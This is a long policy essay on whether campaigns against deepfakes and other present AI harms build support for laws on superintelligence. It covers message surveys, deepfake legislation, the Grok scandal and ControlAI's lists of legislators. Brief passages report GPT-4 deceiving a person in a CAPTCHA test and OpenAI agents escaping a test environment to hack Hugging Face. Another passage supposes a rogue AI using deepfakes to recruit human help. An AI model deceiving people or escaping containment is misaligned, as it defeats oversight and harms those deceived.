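Deepfakes could contribute to a catastrophe even if the two have different causes and remedies. A forged order might deceive a government during a crisis, as the Future of Life Institute's Hamza Chaudhry warned in 2024. By eroding trust, deepfakes could slow the response to a disaster with another cause. An AI system that had escaped control could also use fake faces and voices to get help from people.

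Ntow calls deepfakes a "systemic risk multiplier" because they make other problems worse. She came across a deepfake of a doctor whose advice she followed online. It showed him giving medical advice he had never given, and the person who posted it blocked the real doctor when he tried to contact them. In an epidemic, many such videos could persuade people to refuse treatment or make them doubt genuine instructions. Ntow also cites estimates from the consulting firm Deloitte that put American losses from deepfake-enabled fraud at $12.3 billion in 2023 and project $40 billion by 2027.

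Those losses are serious, but even the larger one is a small fraction of one percent of the American economy. Ntow adds that companies and public agencies now spend heavily on checking who they are dealing with, which makes transactions slower and more expensive. This spending is a cost of deepfakes, but it is also evidence against a slide towards collapse because it shows institutions are adapting. It is unclear whether they are adapting faster than the fakes improve, and in early 2026 there was still limited evidence that deepfakes manipulate people on a large scale outside experiments.

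Deepfakes connect most directly to superintelligence when an AI system itself uses them. Häggström, who expects a rogue AI to work through people it has deceived, noted in 2024 that persuasion was one of the four main categories of dangerous ability that OpenAI monitored. GPT-4 had already shown signs of this skill in tests, including one that involved a CAPTCHA. The fraud against Arup suggests what a more capable system might do, since an AI would not need a body to appear in a video conference.

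But a ban on deepfakes would do little to stop a system that had escaped its developer's control from using them. It would not obey the law, and could probably make its own fakes or use software that people had already downloaded. GPT-4 didn't need a fake face to deceive anyone in those tests. Better defences would be a rule that staff confirm large payments through a separate channel, or the tamper-proof seals that Critch's open letter recommended for genuine images.

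Sexual deepfakes contribute the least to any of these disasters, because their harm does not depend on deceiving anyone. The reason to deal with them is that they hurt people now. An advocate who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would have worked on impersonation of officials and bank staff and left sexual deepfakes to others.

### Habryka's complaint

Some AI safety advocates distrust the attempt to connect the two kinds of harm. In a 2024 online discussion, Oliver Habryka complained that people worried about extinction were deliberately blurring the categories to gain influence with the political left, which he considered generally hostile to technology. He later accused ControlAI of misleading people about deepfakes.

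Habryka gave several examples. He said the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had tried to argue that near-term and long-term harms were the same, and that an introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals, had listed about a dozen AI issues popular on the left before it mentioned an AI takeover. He thought President Biden's executive order was largely about discrimination and bias, and mixed these with catastrophic harms. He claimed that safety staff at OpenAI had gained influence by confusing preventing extinction with protecting the company's brand, which in practice means stopping its chatbot from embarrassing the company. He offered to find links for these examples but did not include them all.

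The examples are not equally convincing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two sets of concerns were connected, not that they were the same, and anyone can check their reasons. A government can put bias and biological weapons in one executive order simply because both involve AI. Erich Grunewald saw the breadth of that order as a good sign, since it suggested that talk of extinction had not pushed present harms aside. The claim about OpenAI is more troubling if true, because a company could then report progress on "safety" while doing nothing about the danger that worried its own staff.

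Baum's advice gives some support to Habryka's suspicion about motives. He wrote that emphasising near-term AI would often be advantageous, because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it. He said this openly, in an academic article, and believed the work would help with both kinds of AI. Still, an advocate who follows this advice has a reason to overstate the connection between them, and should be able to explain which catastrophe a proposed law would make less likely, and how.

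Another participant in the discussion agreed with Habryka that some people were blurring the categories to gain power, but offered a less sinister explanation for much of it. Researchers who worry about a future system cannot experiment on it, so they test a small model or a simple simulated environment and cite the long-term danger as their reason. The participant compared them to psychologists who want to understand the human mind but can only afford to test 20 students. This habit stays within universities in most fields, but AI researchers make many of the decisions at the leading companies, so nobody there finds it odd when a team with "long-term safety" in its name works mostly on short-term problems. The participant wanted the field to hire more computer security specialists, who are more used to thinking about severe threats.

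This reply explains why laboratory research mixes present and future harms, but it explains a political campaign less well. Scientists have to study present systems because no superintelligence exists, but ControlAI could have spoken to legislators about superintelligence in early 2024, as it did by the end of that year.

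## Which warnings move people to act

Most people in Britain say they want stricter control of AI. In Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% of 1,928 British adults polled in late 2025 agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. Figueiredo (2026), in *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*, reported a similar result from a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material. Yet the London march in February 2026 drew only a few hundred people. Nadel (2025), in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called this difference between worry and action a "mobilization gap". A group choosing between campaigns on deepfakes and extinction needs to know which warning makes people act.

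### Jobs and children did best, extinction worst

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

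The study used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, and each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scored around zero if people chose it as the most compelling about as often as the least compelling. This method forces respondents to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one by one often call all of them important. But the scores are relative, so the lowest-scoring message on a strong list could still persuade many people.

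Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and all three scored similarly. Messages about weapons had a modest effect. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. One message lowered the average for mental health. In it, someone said that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero.

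Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups of respondents. It did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. Trump voters and the oldest respondents responded most to messages about weapons, while people aged 25 to 34 preferred those about inequality.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, which people already experience. This complicates the choice between present harms and catastrophic risk. Similarly, the most compelling story in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was set in the future, while the stories it beat came from real news reports. People may respond to a catastrophe if they can picture who causes it and who suffers. That would help a campaign against the misuse of AI more than one against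 superintelligence, where the cause is a machine that nobody has seen.

Respondents in the October survey compared slogans but didn't have to sign or send anything, and a slogan that seems compelling beside three others may not get anyone to write to a politician. The survey also tested only three messages on each theme, so better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

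The authors worked for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper lists no outside funder. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms, so the results suit their argument. But they also worry about extinction and had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring what people do. It had argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that people's grievances about AI "remain fragmented". In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about AI harms and then answered questions about how willing they were to act. The lab had registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result.

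A technology founder new to AI safety described the results in a forum essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

The essay does not explain how the lab calculated the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and measured the others against it. A score of 14 for extinction would then mean 14% of the effect of environmental harms, not that 14% of people were willing to act. If reading about environmental harms made an extra 10% of people willing to act, reading about extinction might have added 1.4%. If environmental harms moved only 1% of people, the same scores would describe differences too small to matter to a campaign. The index ranks the harms but does not show how many people each one would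 bring to a protest.

The petition is better evidence because people had to do something. According to the essay, more than a quarter of participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition calling for AI regulation. The essay does not break the signatures down by harm, so they do not show whether people who read about data centres signed more often than people who read about extinction. It also does not estimate how many people would have signed without reading anything, which could be a high number in a country where so many already want regulation.

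The lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were also more willing to act if they thought the harm was happening now, or if they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for. These are associations, so they don't prove that making people angry would make them act. People who were already politically active may get angry more easily.

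Nadel, the lab's director, had asked for $52,747 on Manifund, a crowdfunding website, to pay for message tests and related research. He planned to test eight versions of the material on about 1,600 participants. In early December 2025, with 15 days left, the appeal had raised nothing. The trial went ahead with more than twice the planned number of participants, and the essay does not name who paid for it. If the lab kept the eight versions, about 430 people saw each one.

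The lab has links to the climate movement. Its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder had worked with Extinction Rebellion. Registering the plan in advance limits how much these links can affect the analysis, but they could still have influenced how the lab wrote or chose the texts. A group without such links could check the environmental result by repeating the trial with its own texts.

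### Deepfakes

Deepfakes were not among the six themes of the American test, and the essay lists no result for deepfakes or sexual images in the British trial. This leaves a large gap in the evidence on ControlAI's campaign, because a poll in which 86% of people support a ban does not show that any of them would campaign for one.

The closest evidence comes from the written answers in Social Change Lab's trial. According to the essay, anger about child safety rose sharply in the week when the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to undress others in pictures peaked. This suggests that sexual deepfakes can provoke the emotion most closely linked to action, at least while they are in the news. A boy who makes a nude image of a classmate also harms a specific person whom other parents can imagine as their own child. Since messages about children had strong results, such a case would probably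 move people.

Warnings about fraud and political deepfakes may work less well. Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that 58% of people said they had encountered deepfakes, and the same share said they had encountered financial fraud. Familiarity could make a warning easier to believe, but it could also make deepfakes seem like another online nuisance. People who see a fake video of a politician also have little reason to feel responsible for him.

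### Starting with present harms and moving to catastrophe

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to connect the two kinds of warning in a single message. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen, so researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious, a research company, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August.

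The message began with problems people already recognised, including lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moved to emerging problems and future ones, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or AI itself threatens humanity. It ended with proposed laws.

In July, the script's move from present harms to catastrophic risk failed to persuade conservatives. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and only liberals found this fairly convincing. For August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future problems as fearmongering.

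Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, their dial scores or who funded the work. Focus groups are usually small, and even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on a result near 50%. Participants also hear one another's opinions. Focus groups can reveal why an argument fails, as when "AI is making people dumber" did badly because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. But focus groups can't show how many Americans would change their minds, or whether anyone would still be worried a month later.

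The August script also included an admission that the risks resembled science fiction, and it replaced July's claim about people becoming dumber with one about AI being dehumanising. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes. Engagious expected from the start that it would have to begin with present problems, and it does not report trying a script that began with the Hugging Face incident. It is therefore unclear whether present harms prepared listeners for the warning or the incident was frightening enough without them.

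In both rounds, participants supported specific legislative proposals: Department of Energy testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for a crisis, stricter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more local control over data centres. In July, people supported these whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them.

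This result helps both sides of the dispute. A campaign could win support for testing and incident reports without mentioning extinction, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope. But if people already support those measures, persuading them to fear a catastrophe adds little. Campaigners would then need that fear mainly for a more drastic demand, such as stopping companies from building superintelligence, which none of the six proposals would have done.

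### Did concern about losing control fall by half?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also claims that fear of losing control of AI is declining. It says that the Seismic Foundation's surveys showed public concern falling from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who worked at Seismic, write in a paper with two colleagues that concern had held steady at around 60% in various polls. They cite Seismic's 2025 survey and an international survey that the British government published in 2023.

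The two accounts cannot both describe answers to the same question in the 2025 survey, and neither gives the wording. One question might have asked whether people were concerned about losing control of AI, and another whether they thought it likely or ranked it among their main worries. The alleged fall is also open to doubt because the only Seismic fieldwork that the paper describes took place in June 2025. The earlier figure of 67% may come from another organisation's survey, possibly in different countries.

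Small differences in wording can greatly change poll results. In a forum post, Noah Wilson compared a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 22% of Americans thought extinction caused by AI was moderately likely within 50 years, with a YouGov poll in which 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction. Because the questions differed, the two results don't show that the fear doubled.

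The paper is the better source on Seismic's data because two of its authors came from the organisation. The essay also misreports the paper's third psychological barrier to warnings about extinction. It says such stories have no hero or victim, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that people have no personal experience of an AI takeover. Still, "around 60%" in "various polls" is a loose description. The claim that concern halved is unproven, though there is only weak evidence that it stayed level.

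Trippenbach and colleagues cite some polls in which concern about AI harms declined and others in which concern about particular harms, such as deepfakes and job losses, grew. They found no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose in August 2025, but searches about AI and suicide rose much more at the same time. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the smaller rise as incidental, though a scandal about a present harm might have led a few people to look up extinction risk.

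### Who might respond

Seismic's survey can also help campaigners decide whom to address. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposed statements, and the researchers combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales. A statistical model then sorted people by their positions on those scales and estimated how likely each person was to belong to each group. To choose the number of groups, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion:

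BIC = −2 log L + k log n

Here L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower value is better. Adding a group always improves the fit but also raises the second term, so it lowers the value only if the better fit outweighs that rise. The researchers settled on 20 groups and picked out five that were more worried about AI and more inclined to take civic action.

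They recommended two of these groups in particular. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly worry about their own jobs and are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are generally better off, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about society as a whole. In this group, 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in war, and 60% thought there was too little regulation.

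World Guardians also mentioned deepfakes, scams and misinformation. A campaign aimed at them could probably discuss both deepfakes and catastrophic risk without seeming to change the subject. But the researchers chose the groups partly because their members were already active, so they might respond to many kinds of campaign.

### Whether worry about one harm spreads

The argument for starting with present harms depends on concern about one AI problem leading to concern about others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough check of this, because American attitudes to one problem changed quickly that year. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times.

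| Opinion | February–March | June–July | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |

Opposition to local data centres rose by almost 12 points in four months, but the share of people who wanted more regulation or expected AI to harm the country did not clearly change. People seem able to turn against a data centre near their home without changing their minds about AI. However, four months may be too short for the concern to spread to AI in general, and the survey had no question about superintelligence.

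The survey is also nearly useless for measuring the effect of the Hugging Face attack, because interviews ended on 19 July, within days of the first news of it. Most people in Engagious' August groups still hadn't heard of the attack, so its effect on public opinion was probably small at first.

Annenberg's results also support Social Change Lab's distinction between worrying and acting. In the June and July survey, 58% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs and 48% on the environment, but environmental harms scored far above jobs on the lab's index. The two studies covered different countries and used different questions, but the results give campaigners reason to be careful about choosing a subject simply because it tops an opinion poll.

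People can also act on a worry without joining a campaign. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Limiting use takes some effort, but a government may never notice it.

Another advantage of campaigning against data centres is that residents can win. The forum essay compares the 300 or so people at the London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended a proposed data centre. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. But the residents knew which project they wanted to stop and who could stop it. No town council can prevent the development of superintelligence, and people who had just defeated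 a data centre might see no reason to keep campaigning.

Social Change Lab's petition was for AI regulation in general, so people who had read about one harm may have signed for rules that covered others. That is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would have signed a petition to ban superintelligence. They could want clean water, secure jobs and safe chatbots and still want the medical advances they expect from more powerful AI. Engagious found some conservative men who feared that China would not hold back even if America did, although most of them supported a binding international agreement. Such an agreement is closer to ControlAI's main demand, but Engagious does not say what it would have prohibited.

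### The public and lawmakers

A message that does badly with the general public may still recruit the people a small group needs. Suppose 1,000 people hear about deepfakes and 250 sign a petition, while another 1,000 hear about extinction and 20 sign, but five of those 20 become full-time volunteers. The deepfake message would score higher on any test that counted signatures, but PauseAI might prefer the extinction message. Neither the American message test nor the British index measures how much a few committed people would do.

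Persuading lawmakers differs from persuading the public because lawmakers can question ControlAI's staff in a private briefing. The finding that extinction persuades the public least therefore does not show that the briefings will fail, and the legislators' signatures that ControlAI has collected do not contradict it. The forum essay's author praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians but thinks that extinction is the wrong subject for building public pressure.

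Many AI safety advocates have long preferred to work with officials and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes this "inside game" of taking jobs in AI labs, government and think tanks. It also describes a danger of public activism, citing OpenAI's lockdown of its San Francisco offices after an activist reportedly made a threat. The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence.

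In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht warns that advocates who try to make AI safety a popular cause are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. His warning applies at least as much to campaigns on present harms as to those on extinction. If a campaign makes voters angry about jobs, they may demand job protection and ignore the tests of advanced models that its organisers wanted. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that advocates should not build a movement narrowly about AI safety, but they still want a broader kind of public pressure.

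Voters may eventually exert that pressure whatever AI safety groups do. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes strong and mostly protective views on AI that increasingly shape how people vote. Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, told the researchers that AI was "for those people up there, it's not for us". A politician could respond by proposing help for workers or a limit on data centres. A politician whom ControlAI had persuaded to support a ban on superintelligence would still have to explain to her why the ban should come first.

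## Whether laws and alliances won on present harms carried over

Surveys can show which warnings people respond to, but not whether passing a law against one AI harm makes it easier to pass a law against another. Since the deepfake campaigns of 2024, the US, Britain and the EU have all legislated against sexual deepfakes. Members of Congress have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In Britain, legislators who supported ControlAI on deepfakes have had a chance to support the group on superintelligence.

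### The Take It Down Act

The main American law on deepfakes is U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online, meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by computer, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The person must not have voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. If the image shows a child, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

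The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a child. Courts must also order offenders to compensate their victims and give up any proceeds.

Like ControlAI's definition of a deepfake, the Act's leaves out humiliating images that are obviously fake.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to take down an image within 48 hours of a victim's report and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice and removal process requirement for platforms*. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. But a cropped or recoloured copy is no longer identical, so the victim may have to file another report.

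These duties do not extend to the companies whose tools make the images. The Act's definition of a covered platform includes sites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for content from users (quoted in Nelson Mullins, 2025). An app that turns a photograph into a nude image and returns it to one customer is not such a forum. The Act also puts no duty on the developer of the image model or the cloud company that runs it.

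In the New Jersey school case that Miotti and Wasil used, the Act would have covered a boy who posted a fake nude image of a classmate, and any social network that ignored her request to remove it. It would not have covered making the image, although other federal law on images of child abuse might have. The Act also does not cover cloned voices, investment scams or forged speeches by politicians.

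Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, the month ControlAI's campaign ended. Francesca Mani, one of the New Jersey students, campaigned for it, as did Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her. Melania Trump later took it up. The Future of Life Institute, which had finished evaluating the deepfake bills in Congress on 31 May 2024, wanted lawmakers to hold model developers accountable, but Congress did not. The 2024 coalition may have drawn more attention to deepfakes, but the law that passed punishes users and regulates platforms, an approach the coalition had called inadequate.

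### Two state laws that go further

The closest American equivalents to supply-chain liability are state laws. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in March 2024 to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI imitation. It lets a performer sue someone who uses a clone of her voice without permission, or a company that distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce such clones. The music industry, a large employer in Nashville, was the main force behind the law. The bill was already before the legislature when the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes began, so the campaign can't have prompted it.

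California extended liability further in October 2025 with a law known as AB 621, which lets victims sue people who knowingly help a deepfake pornography site operate. A company that keeps serving such a site for 30 days after receiving evidence about it risks liability, which could affect hosting and payment companies. San Francisco's city attorney, who had already sued a group of "nudification" sites, sponsored the bill.

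Neither law requires developers of general image models to prevent misuse. A company can argue that its model has many purposes, and that cloning voices or making fake nude images of people is not the primary one.

### Grok, and the British and European laws

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of posts that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

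In this case, one group of companies owned the model, the app and the platform, so a regulator did not have to trace an anonymous app maker or worry about copies that people had already downloaded. The company could change what Grok did for everyone, and it did so once governments objected. That supports ControlAI's argument for putting duties on companies.

The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 made it a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but the offence was not yet in force when the Grok scandal began. Ministers promised during the scandal to bring it into force, and did so in February 2026. Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which predates ControlAI's campaign.

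In December 2025, shortly before the scandal, the government had also announced that it would ban the creation and supply of nudification tools. This is closer to what ControlAI wanted because it applies to companies as well as their customers. But ministers were targeting tools designed to undress people, and a general chatbot that can also do it, such as Grok, is a harder case. The app makers in Miotti and Wasil's example would have been too.

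The EU took a broader approach. It added non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material generated by AI to the practices prohibited by the AI Act. The ban is due to apply from 2 December 2026. The Act governs companies that put a system on the market and organisations that use one professionally, but it largely exempts people who use AI for private purposes. The ban can therefore cover an app maker or a developer, but it leaves the boy in the school case to national criminal law, which is roughly the opposite of what American federal law does.

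| Link in the chain | US federal law | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general image model | No duty under the Take It Down Act | No specific duty to prevent sexual deepfakes of adults | The ban can apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Maker of a nudification app | No duty | Ban on supply, announced in December 2025 | The ban can apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Cloud company | No duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
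| Person who makes an image of an adult | No offence until they publish it or threaten to | Crime in England and Wales since February 2026 | Depends on national law |
| Person who publishes it | Crime since May 2025 | Already a crime | A 2024 directive requires national offences by June 2027 |
| Platform | Removal within 48 hours since May 2026 | Duties under the Online Safety Act | Duties under the Digital Services Act |

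The Grok scandal is the most likely cause of the European ban. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban. Members of the European Parliament and national governments added it after the scandal. The scandal also hastened the British offence, but cannot have caused it, because the UK Parliament had passed the law six months earlier.

AI safety groups had a small documented part in the Grok affair. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had joined consumer and child-safety organisations in a 2025 letter warning that xAI's image tools could lead to a flood of non-consensual deepfakes. Its director reminded reporters of the letter in January. The warning was right, but xAI ignored it, and it probably did not prompt ministers to act, since by then they had the images themselves to respond to.

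ControlAI has one possible connection to the British offence through Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer listed as a supporter of its deepfake statement. In September 2024 she introduced her own bill against making sexual deepfakes, and she then pressed the government to put the offence into the Data Bill. She worked with victims, women's organisations and legal scholars. Her support for the statement does not show that ControlAI gave her the idea, and her bill punished people who make or request deepfakes rather than developers. She already had an interest in abuse of women, including sexual deepfakes, so she may well have done the same without ControlAI.

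### The American fight over state laws

Laws on present harms affected catastrophic-risk policy more clearly in a fight over federal preemption, which stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium feared that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

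The moratorium threatened many laws unrelated to superintelligence. That month Montana became the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes, according to Pluribus News, and more than half the states had laws on intimate deepfakes. State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. They could point to people it would leave unprotected, such as a teenager with a fake nude image online, while advocates of rules on advanced models had no victims to point to.

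Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did not want Congress to override her state's voice law. At the end of June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate. The moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemptions did not apply to a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and child-safety groups feared that companies would use those words to challenge the laws the exemptions were meant to protect.

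Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates how firm the opposition was, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had failed.

Child-safety groups, musicians and state officials had thus protected the states' freedom to regulate advanced AI, though few of them were thinking about extinction. California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, less than three months later. New York's legislature had approved a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December. The New York law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A broad moratorium could have made both laws unenforceable.

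This is the best example of the carry-over that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, but it did not come from the 2024 deepfake campaigns. Tennessee's law had separate supporters. Encode had been in the deepfake coalition and also fought the moratorium, but its sponsorship of frontier-model bills gave it reason enough to do so. The Senate vote left California and New York free to act, but it did not persuade anyone in either state that AI might cause a catastrophe. California's legislature had already passed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, before the moratorium fight began.

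Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations that again exempted child protection but opposed state regulation of AI development.

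Those exemptions could split the alliance. In June 2025 a parent and a sponsor of the RAISE Act both needed the moratorium to fail. If Congress offers a bill that convincingly exempts child-safety laws, the parent would have little at stake, but the sponsor still would. Blackburn's first compromise would also have divided them if its wording had been tighter. If the alliance split, AI safety advocates would need allies who care about frontier laws for their own sake, and a shared campaign on deepfakes does not by itself provide them.

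Technology companies and investors also plan to raise up to $200 million for two political funds before the 2026 midterm elections, according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (García Martínez, 2026), written by a policy adviser at ControlAI. The funds aim to unseat politicians who do not sufficiently support AI development.

The state laws have survived so far. California's has applied since January 2026, and in October New York was still preparing to apply the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal ban on superintelligence and a wider pause on AI development until the US has safety rules, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). Sanders opposed the power of technology companies long before he took up superintelligence, so his support is weak evidence about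 the effect of deepfake campaigns.

### Two lists of British legislators

ControlAI's two British campaigns allow a more direct check because the group published its supporters' names each time. The deepfake page listed 63 people in February 2026, but they probably signed much earlier, since the campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and ControlAI was claiming 64 supporters by January 2025. The superintelligence page listed 120 different people in mid-May 2026.

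Twenty-two people appear on both lists, making up 35% of the deepfake supporters and 18% of the superintelligence supporters. The table groups them by the seat they held when they signed the deepfake statement.

| Legislators | On the deepfake list | Also on the superintelligence list |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 41 | 10 |
| House of Lords | 11 | 7 |
| Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | 11 | 5 |
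| Total | 63 | 22 |

The total understates how willing the earlier supporters were, because 15 of the 41 MPs left the Commons at the general election of July 2024. Ten of the remaining 26 (38%) signed the superintelligence statement, compared with about 5% of all other MPs. MPs who had supported ControlAI on deepfakes were about seven times as likely as other MPs to support it on superintelligence.

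Both lists are slightly short of the totals ControlAI and its allies have claimed, but a few more matches would not change the result much.

#### What the overlap could mean

The deepfake campaign may have made the later one easier. Legislators who had worked with ControlAI would recognise its name and might be more willing to meet its staff. Defenders of present-harms campaigns expect this kind of carryover. Even a few early signatures from these legislators would have been useful when the group had no other supporters to show to hesitant MPs.

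However, people who signed both statements might have signed the second even without the first. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018. Baroness Kidron had campaigned for years on children's safety online, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, had long worked on nuclear risk. Each had a reason to listen to a group concerned about dangerous technology. Other legislators may have signed both because they sign a lot of statements.

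Five of the politicians best known for defending women against abuse supported the deepfake campaign but had not signed the superintelligence statement by May. They are Harriet Harman, Jess Phillips, Baroness Owen, Caroline Nokes and Sarah Owen, the last two of whom have each chaired the Commons committee on women and equalities. Phillips became a minister in 2024, which limits what she can sign, and ControlAI may not have asked the others. Still, if supporting the campaign against sexual deepfakes had led politicians to support action on extinction, at least some of the five would probably have signed.

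Of the second campaign's 120 signatories, 98 had not signed the first campaign's deepfake statement. Many of the MPs among them entered the Commons only in 2024.

#### "Zero contacts"

ControlAI's allies say the superintelligence campaign had no head start. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the group began with "0 parliamentary contacts and no insider help whatsoever". This is hard to reconcile with a list of more than 60 legislators who had publicly supported the group a few months before. The essay does not explain the discrepancy, but it may mean that the new staff had no personal contacts or that they did not use the old list.

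How much the deepfake campaign helped affects how impressive ControlAI's later campaign looks. The essay compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and stresses that it had fewer advantages than any of them. Its closest comparison is Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won support from 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. Without the 22 names that also appear on the deepfake list, ControlAI's list still has 98 names, or more than 70 a year counting from December 2024. The deepfake list therefore can't explain the group's speed, though it may have helped at the start.

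Even the starting date is uncertain. The essay gives December 2024, ControlAI's page on its British work gives November, and García Martínez gives September. If the earliest date is right, the rate without the shared names falls to about 60 a year, and the first briefings took place within three months of the end of the deepfake campaign, when supporters would still have remembered the group.

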